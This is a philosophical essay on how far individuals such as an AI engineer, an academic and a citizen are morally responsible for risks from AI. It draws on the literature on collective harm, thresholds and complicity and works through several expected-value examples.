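Kristin Shrader-Frechette's *Ethics of Scientific Research* (1994) bases scientists' obligations on their abilities. According to Scientific American, Shrader-Frechette argues that scientists must not do research that is biased, puts people at unjustified risk, ignores their informed consent, seriously endangers the environment or unjustly turns public resources into private profit. They should also do research that serves the public good and ensure that the results harm nobody. Most of the prohibitions don't depend on special ability,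 since nobody may put others at unjustified risk. The positive duties do depend on it, but no scientist can ensure that a result never harms anyone.

A duty can also come from having helped create the risk. In *Physics in the Contemporary World*, Robert Oppenheimer said that physicists felt a "peculiarly intimate responsibility" for suggesting, supporting and largely building atomic weapons. The engineer is in a similar position, and so, to a smaller extent, is the academic if companies use his findings. A citizen who pays for a chatbot has done little to create the risk.

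Professional roles can also create duties. The National Academies' *Appendix M Extract from Report On Being a Scientist* says that researchers have responsibilities to society as well as to science, though it acknowledges that the consequences of basic research are almost impossible to foresee. Joseph Rotblat, who left the bomb project in 1944, later wanted scientists to take an oath. Wolpert quotes the oath, which includes the promise "I will consider the ethical implications of my work before I take action". An oath can bind the people who take it, and a university post brings duties to teach and advise honestly, but the citizen has no such role.

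Finally, the public may depend on experts. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, argues that people with information about AI must be clear, honest and forthcoming, because the people who buy and use AI usually can't assess it. Dent cites two researchers who sent 42 records requests to authorities in 23 American states, asking about software that helped officials make decisions. Only one authority could provide information about the algorithms and how they were developed.

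ChemistryViews' *On the Responsibility of the Scientist* goes further and says that only the scientist who made the discovery must step in. That is too strong for AI, because thousands of people understand the published research. The public depends heavily on the engineer for facts that only she and her colleagues have seen, but much less on any one academic, unless a minister asks for his advice and acts on it. An academic who is asked owes the minister an honest answer, including how unsure he is.

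The academic's duties come from his role, his abilities, any risks his research creates, and sometimes other people's dependence on him. The citizen's duty comes almost entirely from her ability to help, unless her neighbours start treating her as their expert.

Knowing about a danger matters because it makes people able to help, lets them foresee harm, and leads others to rely on them. Knowledge does not create a duty by itself. A person who understood AI perfectly but was stranded on an island without a radio would not owe anybody a warning.

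Duties that come from knowledge do seem to punish people for learning. A citizen who reads safety reports takes on a burden, while her brother, who didn't read them, owes nothing. But a doctor could make the same complaint about medical school, and few people would accept it as a reason to refuse help in a medical emergency. An engineer also cannot escape responsibility by leaving a worrying test report unopened, because negligence covers dangers she should have noticed.

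### How far the duty goes

Biologists have had to work out the limits of such duties, because research on a dangerous virus can help both vaccine makers and terrorists. In *Taking Due Care* (2008), Frida Kuhlau and colleagues proposed five conditions. Biologists have an obligation to prevent a harm if:

- preventing it falls within their professional responsibility;
- they have the capacity to prevent it;
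- they could reasonably foresee it;
- it is greater than the benefits of the research;
- there is no easier way to prevent it.

"Taking Due Care: Moral Obligations in Dual Use Research" concludes that biologists have no duty to prevent bioterrorism, because preventing it is far beyond them. But it argues that they should think about how others might misuse their work, protect dangerous materials and knowledge, and report suspicious activity.

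Under these conditions, none of the three people has a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe, because none of them can. The engineer does have a duty to check whether her model refuses dangerous requests in languages other than English. But the last condition would nearly always excuse the engineer, because a regulator could prevent most AI harms more easily than she could. It would be better to ask whether the regulator will actually prevent the harm.

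Philosophers have argued for years about how to share out responsibility for climate change, and some have begun to apply the same five principles to AI:

- *Effectiveness.* Responsibility goes to whoever can achieve the most with it, which usually means governments and large companies.
- *Equality.* Either everybody gets an equal share, or the shares are set so that the risks and benefits of AI end up more equal.
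- *Desert.* In climate ethics, this often means that those who made the mess clean it up. Much of the feared harm from AI hasn't happened yet, so the principle has to look at who is creating the risks, and it points to the companies and the people who work for them.
- *Need.* Climate negotiators often excuse poor countries from paying. With AI, excusing the most vulnerable people could also leave them without a say, so there is a case for giving them more responsibility.
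- *Ability.* Those with more knowledge, money, control or political influence should do more.

Assigning responsibility by effectiveness, desert or ability gives mostly the same order, with companies and governments first, then the engineer, and the citizen near the end. Assigning it by equality or need gives the citizen a larger part, mainly because her interests are at stake and the people making the decisions may not share them.

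### Responsibility without influence

Some philosophers who apply these principles to AI add that responsibility requires matching influence. It is unfair and irrational to make a board responsible for an organisation's finances without letting it make any financial decisions. So if society wants ordinary people to help guide AI, it must also give them some power to do so.

This works well for assigned responsibilities. If the engineer's manager makes her responsible for the safety of a model, she can fairly demand the authority to delay its release. If the manager refuses, the manager should answer for most of what follows. But nobody assigned the academic to worry about AI. His duty, if he has one, comes from what he knows and can do, so it may be that nobody owes him a say in decisions about AI.

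Under the principle that "ought implies can", nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. Someone who understands the danger of an AI release but can't stop it therefore has no duty to stop it. If they can publish a test that shows why the release is dangerous, they may have a duty to do that. A person who can do very little has only a small duty, however well they understand the danger.

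But people can become more able to act. The citizen could learn how her legislature works, and the academic could learn to explain his results to people who don't read papers. If there is good reason for them to have more influence, they have some reason to build it, since otherwise anyone could avoid a duty by staying helpless. In that case, people who already have influence also have some reason to help them.

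The same philosophers also consider the reverse principle, "can implies ought". It is clearly false in general, since being able to build a weapon is no reason to build one. But they suggest that it holds to some extent when everyone agrees that something should be done and the only question is who should do it. Then anyone who can help should help, as long as the burden on her is reasonable.

Even with that restriction, the idea has problems. People agree that AI should go well but disagree about whether that means building it faster, more slowly or stopping. Agreement on the goal also wouldn't be enough to give everyone who can help a duty to do so. If twenty strong swimmers see a child in trouble and one has already reached her, the other nineteen can jump in but have no duty to. Being able to help gives a person a reason to help, but whether there is an obligation depends on what others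 are doing, how great a sacrifice helping would require and how much good it would do.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 AI experts who should deal with 24 risks. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method in late 2025, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts rated how responsible seven types of actor are, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

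Experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high. "Affected stakeholders", who include members of the public, mostly got 2 or 3. Yet the experts rated these stakeholders and AI users as the most vulnerable, at 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. One expert warned that giving responsibility to people without influence could do harm by "misplacing accountability".

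This supports the view that emphasizing individual duty can distract from the companies and governments that could do most. But the result partly reflects how Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility. Their definition combined obligation, capability and causal influence, so powerful actors were bound to score well. The study also rated types of actor rather than individuals, so it can't show how much of a developer's responsibility, rated 5, belongs to one of its engineers, or whether a member of the public who understands the risks should do more than one who doesn't.

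### How sure does a person have to be?

Suppose the academic thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. Expecting that it won't happen doesn't relieve him of responsibility. A dam inspector who thinks a dam above a town has a 10% chance of bursting this winter can't keep quiet just because it will probably hold.

In the Delphi study, the experts on average put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming nobody added new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk management frameworks would count a 10% chance as intolerable. But their definition of a catastrophe included $100 billion in financial losses as well as a million deaths, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. Experts who volunteer for a study of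 AI risks may also be more worried than most, and Saeri and colleagues accept that some biases may have inflated the estimates.

How much certainty a person needs depends on what she is thinking of doing. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *r* the share of the danger that her act would remove, *L* the size of the loss, and *c* the cost of acting, including any harm done if the alarm is false. On a simple view, she has good reason to act when:

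*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Two experts who put *p* at 2% and 40% differ by a factor of 20. They might well disagree about whether to resign from a frontier company, which is a large sacrifice, but agree that reporting a fault is worth an hour. For people with little influence, *r* is usually much harder to estimate than *p*. Nobody knows whether the citizen's letter to her representative has one chance in a thousand of mattering or one in a billion, a much wider range than the experts' estimates of *p*.

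Disagreement should still make people less confident. If the academic puts the risk at 40%, and an equally able colleague with the same evidence puts it at 2%, he should probably lower his estimate somewhat, but he shouldn't lower it to zero. A patient whose two doctors disagree about whether a lump is cancer still has reason to take it seriously.

The citizen's choice is harder when experts disagree about what would help. Some think that slowing AI in America would make everyone safer, while others think it would give less careful developers the lead. If she can't tell who is right, the size of the danger doesn't help her choose a campaign, because *r* could be negative, meaning her efforts could make things worse. But she can support measures that make sense on both views, such as better testing and honest reports of accidents.

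The citizen also has some freedom to choose which danger to work on. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts for their three greatest concerns, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer. If she spends her time on job losses instead of rogue AI, she isn't neglecting her duty.

Learning more before acting is worthwhile if it might change what a person does and if waiting would do little harm. Rowland and Molina checked their chemistry before they called for a ban, but they didn't wait for anyone to find a hole in the ozone layer, which took another eleven years. An engineer who suspects that her model gives dangerous answers in another language can try 200 questions in an afternoon, and she should do that before she alarms anybody. A citizen could read about AI for ten years and still be unable to check the companies' tests. After the first few months, more reading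 is mostly a way of putting off acting.

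## Is there reason to act if one person makes no difference?

When the citizen finally sits down to write to her representative, a friend may point out that one letter won't change anything. The engineer hears much the same when she talks about resigning. Both are facing a problem of collective harm, meaning harm that many people's acts bring about together although no single act seems to matter. Collective harm is puzzling because each of these claims is plausible but they can't all be true:

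- If many people's acts together cause a serious harm, that harm gives each of them a reason not to join in.
- A harm gives a person a reason not to do something only if doing it would make the harm worse.
- Many people's acts can together cause a serious harm even though no single act makes it any worse.

Suppose 10,000 people ruin a lake by each taking a few too many fish, and the lake would be just as ruined if any one of them had stayed home. The damage seems to give each of them a reason to stop, but it doesn't if a person has a reason to act only when acting would make a difference. The same puzzle arises when people could prevent a harm together, for instance by writing letters.

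Some philosophers accept that nobody at the lake has done anything wrong. Others deny that such a lake could exist, or hold that an act can help without making a difference.

### Bandits, torturers and drops of water

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, imagined a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The next week, the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim that he has hurt no one, but the villagers are exactly as hungry as the week before.

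Glover thought this excuse was absurd. If it takes 100 missing beans to make a noticeable difference, he proposed, a bandit who takes one has done a hundredth of that harm. But dividing a result equally among the people who caused it can give strange answers. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) repeats Derek Parfit's example of five people who together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person should stay with the group rather than save a stranger, so the stranger dies needlessly.

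Parfit's best-known case, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is about a thousand torturers. Each used to have one victim, and gave him a thousand tiny increases in electric current. Now each torturer presses a button that gives all thousand victims a single increase, too small for anyone to feel. The victims suffer as much as before, but each torturer can say that he made nobody's pain worse. Julia Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* uses a simpler version with one victim, in which a thousand people each turn the same dial up by one notch.

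Parfit also described a case about doing good. Ten thousand people lie in the desert, painfully thirsty, and another ten thousand each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The driver will divide the water equally among the thirsty people, so each pint gives each of them one extra drop. Together, the pints would end the suffering, but no one can feel the difference one drop makes.

Parfit replied that acts can be wrong because of effects nobody can perceive, though Vance (2025) points out that Parfit thought it less controversial to appeal to the harm a group does together. Kagan finds the idea of a pain nobody can feel hard to take seriously, and looks for another solution.

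### The chance of tipping the balance

Kagan defends consequentialism, the view that an act's results make it right or wrong. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. This is a threshold case, in which harm occurs, or grows by a step, only when enough people have acted. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise. But a customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so on average buying one chicken leads to one more chicken.

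This average is the expected value of the act, which anyone can work out by multiplying each possible result by its chance and adding up. Suppose that every 50th resignation from an AI company delays a project by 30 days, because managers can cover for the people who leave until 50 have gone. A random resignation then delays the project on average by:

1/50 × 30 days = 0.6 days

That is about 14 hours, although 49 resignations out of 50 delay nothing at all.

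The order in which people resign doesn't matter. If exactly 100 people resign, each of them made a difference, because 99 resignations would have caused one delay instead of two. If 117 resign, none of them did, not even the 100th, because if she had stayed, the next person to leave would have been the 100th instead. For someone who has no idea what the total will be, the chance that it will be a multiple of 50 is 1 in 50, so the expected delay from resigning is still 0.6 days.

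Kagan accepts one exception, for a customer who somehow knows that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, and therefore that her own purchase won't trigger an order. A consequentialist has no objection to her buying a chicken unless she influences other shoppers.

The torturers are a harder case, because there doesn't seem to be any notch that triggers the pain. Kagan argues that there must be. Suppose somebody asks the victim at each setting whether he is in pain. He says no at zero and yes at 1,000, so his answer has to change somewhere in between. The change could be slight. He might report mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next. But somebody's notch made a difference to how the victim felt, and none of the torturers can be sure that it wasn't his own. Kagan concludes that all cases of collective harm are threshold cases.

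### Slack in the system

Mark Budolfson argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) that people usually know more than Kagan assumes, and that this can make their chance of reaching a threshold far smaller than the average suggests. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour buys the rest cheaply to burn in a stove. If Richard sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time.

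Crossing the sharp threshold of 18,000 sales adds 5,000 shirts, but the customer knows that sales are nowhere near that number, so her expected effect is almost zero. If she reasoned like Kagan's customer, she might instead give herself a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing the 5,000 extra shirts, which would make her expected effect one shirt.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains are full of this sort of slack, and that the slack can be small as long as it is reliable. For instance, American ranchers who lease grazing land from the government tend to keep as many cattle as their permits allow, so a slightly lower price for beef hardly changes the size of their herds.

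AI companies could have slack too. Suppose a company has 400 engineers, and a project slips by 30 days only if at least 50 of them leave in the same quarter. In a normal quarter, each has a 5% chance of leaving, independently of the others, so about 20 leave. One engineer's resignation causes the delay only if exactly 49 of her colleagues also leave, and the chance of that is about six in a billion. Her expected effect falls from 0.6 days to about a sixtieth of a second.

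The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies, in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), that slack works like this only when other people are predictable. If a social movement is urging people to change what they do, nobody knows how many will, so nobody can be sure that a threshold is far off. Suppose the same company has a 1% chance of a scandal, after which any number of the engineer's colleagues from 0 to 99 is equally likely to leave. This adds 1% × 1% × 30 days, or a little over four minutes, to the expected delay. Four minutes is far less than 0.6 days, but roughly 15,000 times as long as a sixtieth of a second.

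So Budolfson is right that you can't calculate your chance of making a difference just by dividing one by the number of people involved. But treating a very small chance as no chance is a mistake, which Chappell calls "rounding to zero" in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021). In the engineer's case, nearly all of the expected effect comes from the unlikely quarter in which many people leave at once.

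In *The problem of collective impact*, Asker (2023) discusses Brian Hedden's view that people seldom know where the thresholds are or how many others will act, and that Kagan's answer therefore holds in most real cases. Asker objects that ignorance alone can't give someone a strong reason to act. If it could, a person could create such a reason by refusing to find out how the system works. An engineer who hopes that her resignation will delay a project should have some evidence that it might, such as a manager's complaint that the team is already short-staffed.

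### Cases with no sharp threshold

Kagan's argument also requires a threshold in every case, and Nefsky argues that some cases don't have one. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but after enough grains are gone there is no heap. Nefsky thinks some harms are like this. For example, a fish population can lose its healthy ability to replenish itself without the capture of any particular fish making the difference.

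Someone who agrees with Nefsky can also question Kagan's test of asking the victim about his pain. A tired man asked twice at setting 400 might say "no" and then "perhaps a little", although he feels the same both times. A change in his answer between settings 400 and 401 therefore wouldn't prove that his pain had changed.

In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell replies that either many of the acts each make a very small difference or a few trigger large changes, and that the expected value is much the same either way. He also argues that the vagueness in many of Nefsky's examples comes from the words used to describe them. "Healthy" is a vague word, but the number of fish in a lake is precise, and every fish taken leaves one fewer to breed.

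This reply works well for fish but less well for pain, because a precise current doesn't guarantee an equally precise feeling. Gunnemyr (2024) argues in *Making a vague difference* that Nefsky has found serious gaps in Kagan's argument but hasn't shown that its conclusion is false.

Nefsky has another objection, which applies even if every notch has some chance of hurting. With a single victim, the expected harm from one notch might be a fifth of a barely noticeable increase in pain. If each torturer gets a back massage for taking part, the massage could outweigh that harm, and consequentialists would then have to approve of all one thousand torturers. Chappell answers that whether the massage outweighs the harm depends on how long the pain lasts, since even a tiny increase is serious if it goes on for decades. If the massages do add up to more good than the victim's agony does harm, people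 may still object to torturing one person for the sake of many small pleasures, but that objection is not about whether each torturer makes a difference.

The dispute about vague thresholds matters less for AI than for pain, because events such as a model release, a vote on a bill or a manager's decision on a budget nearly always have thresholds, even if nobody knows where they are. What one person can expect to achieve depends much more on how much slack there is than on how that dispute is resolved.

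### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution is to reject an assumption that nearly everyone else in the debate makes. Her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, describes it as the assumption that an act can't help to bring about an outcome unless it makes a difference to it. Her later essay *The Problem of Collective Impact* gives the example of Americans who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton in 2016. Many of them thought of their vote as a small but real step towards electing her, and probably never considered that she might win or lose by one vote. Nefsky thinks they were right to see their votes that way.

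She doesn't claim that every contribution helps. Suppose a driver sees that somebody has already paid her parking meter until six o'clock, when parking becomes free, but adds more coins anyway. The police see a time after six on the meter and don't give her a ticket. Her coins are part of the reason, but they were useless because she was never in danger of getting a ticket for lack of coins.

Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, sets out the conditions that separate useful contributions from useless ones. On Nefsky's account, an act that could be part of what causes an outcome can help to bring it about if, at the time:

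- the outcome might happen;
- it might fail to happen;
- it might fail to happen at least partly because there weren't enough acts of that type.

Pouring a pint into the water cart meets all of these conditions if it isn't yet settled whether there will be enough water. An academic who signs a letter supporting an AI safety bill can help in the same way if the bill might fail partly for lack of signatures. If the president is certain to veto the bill and Congress can't override the veto, the signature can't help it become law.

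Nefsky thinks the strength of the reason to act depends on how serious the outcome is, how much the person can contribute and, plausibly, how open the outcome still is. She also thinks the resulting duty is imperfect, meaning that a person meets it by acting often enough rather than at every opportunity. A citizen who writes several letters a year, for example, does nothing wrong by passing up one chance to write another.

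Asker objects that, on Nefsky's account, the reason to help in complicated cases like climate change rests on a small chance of making a small contribution, since laws or inventions may settle the outcome whatever individuals do. Asker also objects that Nefsky criticizes expected value for sometimes giving people only weak reasons, when her own account can give reasons that are just as weak.

Asker's other objection concerns what counts as an act of the same type. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, requires that a reason to give water not be one that a person could satisfy equally well by holding up a supportive banner. But if "adding water" is the type of act that helps, then someone who adds a single drop has done that type of act, and ten thousand drops wouldn't save anybody. Similarly, an engineer who resigns and one who takes long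 lunches are both withholding labour from the company. Asker admits that much of the problem is solved if bigger contributions give people stronger reasons. That seems right, but it means measuring contributions, which brings back much of Kagan's arithmetic.

Fanciullo changes the desert story by replacing the other people who have water with a machine, which will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding a pint now seems pointless. Nefsky could reply that machines don't act, so the sufferers couldn't go thirsty for lack of *acts* of adding water. But suppose there are 9,999 machines with a pint each, and each is as likely to release its pint as a person would have been. If machines don't count, a person with a pint has no reason to add it, even if everyone else on Earth is in the desert and will die without enough water. This is hard to believe, since her pint would do as much good as it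 would if people held the others.

In another version, the people with water selfishly intend to keep it, but they are standing on a slippery floor and will quite likely spill it into the cart by accident. Accidental spills are still acts, so on Nefsky's account a person has just as much reason to add her pint as in the original story. Fanciullo feels that she has less reason, and suspects that the other people's intentions matter.

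Suppose 30 of the engineer's colleagues are about to leave, either for better salaries or because they are willing to refuse dangerous work if enough others join them. If the same number are certain to leave either way, it is hard to see why their motives should change how much good her own resignation would do. In real life the number wouldn't stay the same, because colleagues who are willing to refuse may do so when they see her refuse. This may be part of why intentions seem to matter.

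### One researcher, one subscription, one vote

Suppose 400 researchers contribute equally to a year of progress at an AI company. Each researcher's share is about 0.9 days. On Kagan's approach, that is a fair first guess at how much the company would slow down if one of them left and nobody replaced her. Budolfson's point about slack could make the figure much lower. If every experiment has to wait for computers, losing one researcher hardly slows the work. On the other hand, if she is the only person who understands why a training run keeps failing, her leaving could delay the whole project for weeks, so she plainly makes a difference. On Nefsky's account, a researcher's work helps to build the system as long as the system might arrive late partly because too little such work was done, which is nearly always the case. If the system is dangerous, all these views allow that she may have a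 reason to stop working on it, but they differ greatly on how strong that reason is. If her job is to make the system safer, the same reasoning favours staying.

The citizen pays $20 a month for a chatbot subscription. If the company takes in $10 billion a year and every dollar buys the same amount of progress, her $240 funds about three-quarters of a second of the year's work. The real effect of cancelling is probably even smaller, because a company that plans its spending from forecasts and investors' money won't change that spending over one lost customer among the thousands who come and go each week. If she uses the chatbot heavily, serving her may even cost the company more than $20 a month, in which case it would save money if she left. Chappell's reply to Budolfson would be stronger during a growing boycott, when nobody could predict how many others would leave. Nefsky's account would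 also give her more reason to cancel then, since the company might change its behavior partly because of cancellations. Without a boycott, her reason to cancel is very weak on any of these views, and using the chatbot for something worthwhile could easily outweigh it.

A vote can have a much larger expected benefit than a cancelled subscription. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory* (2022) outlines Zach Barnett's argument that, in a reasonably close election, the chance of casting the deciding vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens. Roughly, the losing candidate has at least a 5% chance of finishing with between 45% and 50% of the vote. With 10 million voters, that range contains 500,000 possible totals, so each has on average at least a 1 in 10 million chance. If the better candidate would benefit 10 million citizens by $100 each, a vote for that candidate has an expected benefit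 of about $100 in total. Budolfson would add that the chance becomes far smaller if one candidate has a safe and reliable lead.

Even in a close election, the citizen has to know which candidate is better. Chappell points out that people often mistake doubts about this for doubts about whether a vote matters, and that the doubts about the candidates would remain even if her vote were certain to decide the result. These doubts are serious in AI policy, because experts disagree about whether slowing AI in one country would make people safer, and the candidates may have nearly the same AI policy.

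People often say that personal choices are futile and that we should vote for better policies instead. Freiman (2024) argues that this is inconsistent, since the reasoning that makes a bicycle ride futile makes a vote futile too. Freiman doesn't say whether the reasoning is sound. If Barnett is right, a vote in a close election is more likely to affect the outcome than an ordinary purchase is, but a vote in a safe district doesn't have this advantage.

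Letters may have better odds than either, because so few people write them. Suppose a representative asks her staff for a briefing on AI in any week when at least ten letters about it arrive, and the average is seven. If people write independently of one another, the chance that exactly nine other letters arrive this week, making the citizen's letter the tenth, is about one in ten. If the average is only two letters a week, the chance is about one in 5,000. A briefing is a much smaller result than a law, but this is one of the few cases where someone with little influence could have a good chance of making a visible difference.

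### How AI differs from climate change

Most arguments about collective harm have been about buying chicken, voting and emitting carbon dioxide. *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality* describes a common way to estimate the harm from one person's emissions, which is to multiply her share of the world's total by the harm that climate change is expected to cause. Because the share is tiny and the harm is enormous, the estimate depends heavily on both figures. An advantage of the method is that a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it.

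Far fewer people build advanced AI than burn fuel. If it would take 50 or 500 resignations to delay a project, one resignation is a noticeable fraction of the number needed, while one person's driving is never a noticeable fraction of total emissions. Influence over AI is also spread much less evenly than influence over emissions. Dividing the risk equally among a company's staff would assign too much to the engineer and far too little to the executive who approves the release. A person should ask what she in particular could delay, change or reveal before she tries to calculate her share.

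AI may also differ from climate change in whether the harm can be partly reduced. Climate damage is mostly a matter of degree, so lower emissions generally mean less damage even if other people do nothing. The same is true of some harms from AI, including fraud and lost jobs. But a loss of control over AI could be a single catastrophe that either happens or doesn't. In that case, one person's efforts might delay it or make it less likely, but wouldn't make it less severe.

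This weakens the argument from slack, because Richard knew his monthly shirt sales for years, whereas nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes that would help work out how close the next one is. But not knowing where a threshold lies is no evidence that it is near, as Asker says about ignorance in general.

Partial success can also be worth less when any one of several actors could cause the same catastrophe. Suppose five companies are racing to build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is about 41%, and stopping one company lowers it to about 34%. If each company has a 60% chance, the total risk is about 99%, and stopping one lowers it only to about 97%. Stopping one company reduces the total risk less in the second race, even though each company there is six times as likely to cause a disaster.

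Individual effort can still be worthwhile if it makes a catastrophe less likely, even if it can't make one milder. But its effect is hard to judge, even afterwards. If the engineer's work on testing lowers the chance of a disaster from 20% to 19.9%, nobody will ever be able to tell whether her work prevented one. A resignation that delays a project by 0.6 days on average may not lower the risk at all, unless somebody uses the extra time to make the system safer.

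## Is taking part wrong, even if it changes nothing?

Suppose the engineer concludes that her resignation would almost certainly delay nothing. She may still feel that she shouldn't be helping. If a man joins a crowd throwing stones at a family's house, few people would excuse him because the windows would have broken without him. Several philosophers think this reaction is right, and that taking part in a wrong can matter apart from any effect it has.

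### Kutz and the bombing of Dresden

In February 1945 Allied bombers destroyed the centre of Dresden and killed tens of thousands of people. The philosopher Christopher Kutz considers the raids inhumane and strategically worthless, and thinks the people who ordered them almost certainly had reason to see this. About 8,000 airmen took part. The city would have burned even if any one of them had not taken part, so each could tell the survivors that he hadn't caused their suffering.

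That excuse depends on two principles, which *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* quotes. The first is that people are accountable for a harm only if what they did made a difference to it. The second is that they are accountable only if they could control whether it happened. If both are true, no ordinary airman is accountable for the bombing of Dresden.

Kutz argues in *Complicitous Accountability* (2000) that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it in some form. Each airman who bombed Dresden meant to do his part in a project that he and the others understood in much the same way. He can therefore truly say "we bombed Dresden", and he is accountable for what they did together, "independently of the actual difference I make".

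This responsibility has limits. An airman isn't responsible if a crewmate robs a bar that night, because robbing bars isn't part of the shared project. He also isn't responsible for results that nobody in the group could reasonably have expected.

In another of Kutz's cases, closer to the engineer's, a pacifist works on a project for the US Department of Defense, though she doesn't want to help develop weapons. Kutz holds her accountable because she intentionally takes part in the department's work. Another philosopher, Gregory Mellema, thinks her ties to the department may only taint her, meaning that she could reasonably feel ashamed of the weapons without being responsible for them.

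Kutz may not have needed to give up on causation. Each airman helped cause the fire, just as each of the three people helped push the car over the cliff, although no single person was needed in either case. Requiring some causal involvement also helps with harms that involve no joint project. Farmers who have never met and share no intention can between them exhaust a region's soil, and it can be fair to blame them for it.

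Collins and de Haan (2021), in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, accept that a person can be to blame for what others do, but think Kutz's principle often implies that people are to blame for too much. They imagine three young adults who want to protect their youngest sibling from a bully. Two of them tell the bully off, but the oldest beats him up, which the other two did not expect and would never have approved of. Under Kutz's principle, those two are still accountable for the beating, though perhaps to a lesser degree, because it was a foreseeable way of pursuing the shared aim.

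Collins and de Haan propose that members of a group are responsible for more of what it does when they share intentions, influence one another and know what the others are doing. Their responsibility ranges from only their own part, among strangers, to everything the group does, in a tight conspiracy. On this view, the engineer is responsible for much of what her post-training team does, since she reviews her teammates' work and argues with them every day. She is much less responsible for a contract that the sales department signed without telling her.

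Other philosophers would extend Kutz's principle. An employee who cares nothing for the company's mission and works there only for the salary probably does not intend to further any joint project. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would count knowing participation as well. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* bases complicity on the person's professional role instead, because the role depends on the principles of the organisation that created it. Someone whose job is to make a model as capable as possible has taken on part of the company's aims, whatever she privately thinks of them.

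### How complicit is each person?

The accounts so far mostly concern whether a person shares in a wrong. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) work out how much blame that person deserves. Lepora worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and aid workers often face this problem, for instance when a warlord takes some of the food meant for starving people.

Lepora and Goodin define complicity as contributing, at least potentially, to a wrong that somebody else commits. The getaway driver in a bank robbery is more than complicit, because he carries out the robbery together with the others. A neighbour who merely suspects the robbers is less than complicit, unless they carry on because they know he'll never call the police, in which case his silence contributes to the robbery. Lepora and Goodin also hold that knowingly contributing is enough for complicity, even if the contributor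 neither joins in nor shares the wrongdoers' purpose.

The amount of blame depends on four factors:

- *Badness.* How bad is the wrong itself?
- *Responsibility.* Did the person act voluntarily? Did she know, or could and should she have known, that she was contributing and that it was wrong?
- *Contribution.* How essential was her help, how close was it to the wrong in the chain of causes, and could she reverse it? Helping to make the plan also counts for more than following it.
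- *Shared purpose.* How far did she want what the wrongdoers wanted?

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Someone who has no responsibility for an act deserves no blame for it, which is why nobody blames a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Sam deserves more blame than Jim, even though Jim's act is worse.

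Suppose that the engineer's company is doing something seriously wrong by building its next system. Four people connected with it would come out roughly like this:

| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training engineer | High. She has heard the arguments and could find another job | Direct, and hard to reverse once the model exists | Wants to build the system, but doesn't want to endanger anyone |
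| Safety researcher | High, for the same reasons | Mixed. He reduces some dangers, but his work may also help the company release models sooner | Wants the system to be safe, and may oppose building it so fast |
| Cafeteria worker | Low, unless she has followed the debate | Tiny and remote. The engineers could eat elsewhere | None |
| Paying user | Varies. The citizen has read the safety reports, but most users haven't | Tiny and remote, and she can cancel at any time | Wants a useful product |

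The pre-training engineer is the most complicit of the four on nearly any reading. The safety researcher's complicity is the hardest to judge, because it is unclear whether his work makes the outcome better or worse. Lepora and Goodin would add that any contribution he makes to the wrong counts against staying, even if staying is the lesser evil.

If the cafeteria worker reads a book about AI risk, she becomes more responsible for her contribution, but that contribution is still only making lunch. This suggests that knowledge adds a lot of blame for people who do important work and very little for everyone else.

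The formula gives results that are very hard to believe when the wrong is enormous. Suppose that risking a global catastrophe is a million times as bad as robbing a bank, and that the cafeteria worker contributes a ten-thousandth as much as someone whose help is essential. If she knows all about the danger, the formula makes her 100 times as blameworthy as a clerk who willingly gave the robbers the only key to the vault. So either blame doesn't rise in proportion to the badness of the wrong, or help as remote as cooking doesn't count. Lepora and Goodin could say that the cooking doesn't count if it could never affect what the company does, since they exclude acts that are bound to make no causal difference.

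### Who counts as taking part?

If participation is what matters, we need a way to decide who participates. A test based on causal contribution includes the firm that supplies an AI company's electricity, the academic whose papers its staff read, and a citizen who once posted on a gardening forum that is now in the training data. A test based on shared intention leaves them out, but it may also leave out an engineer who privately hopes the project will fail.

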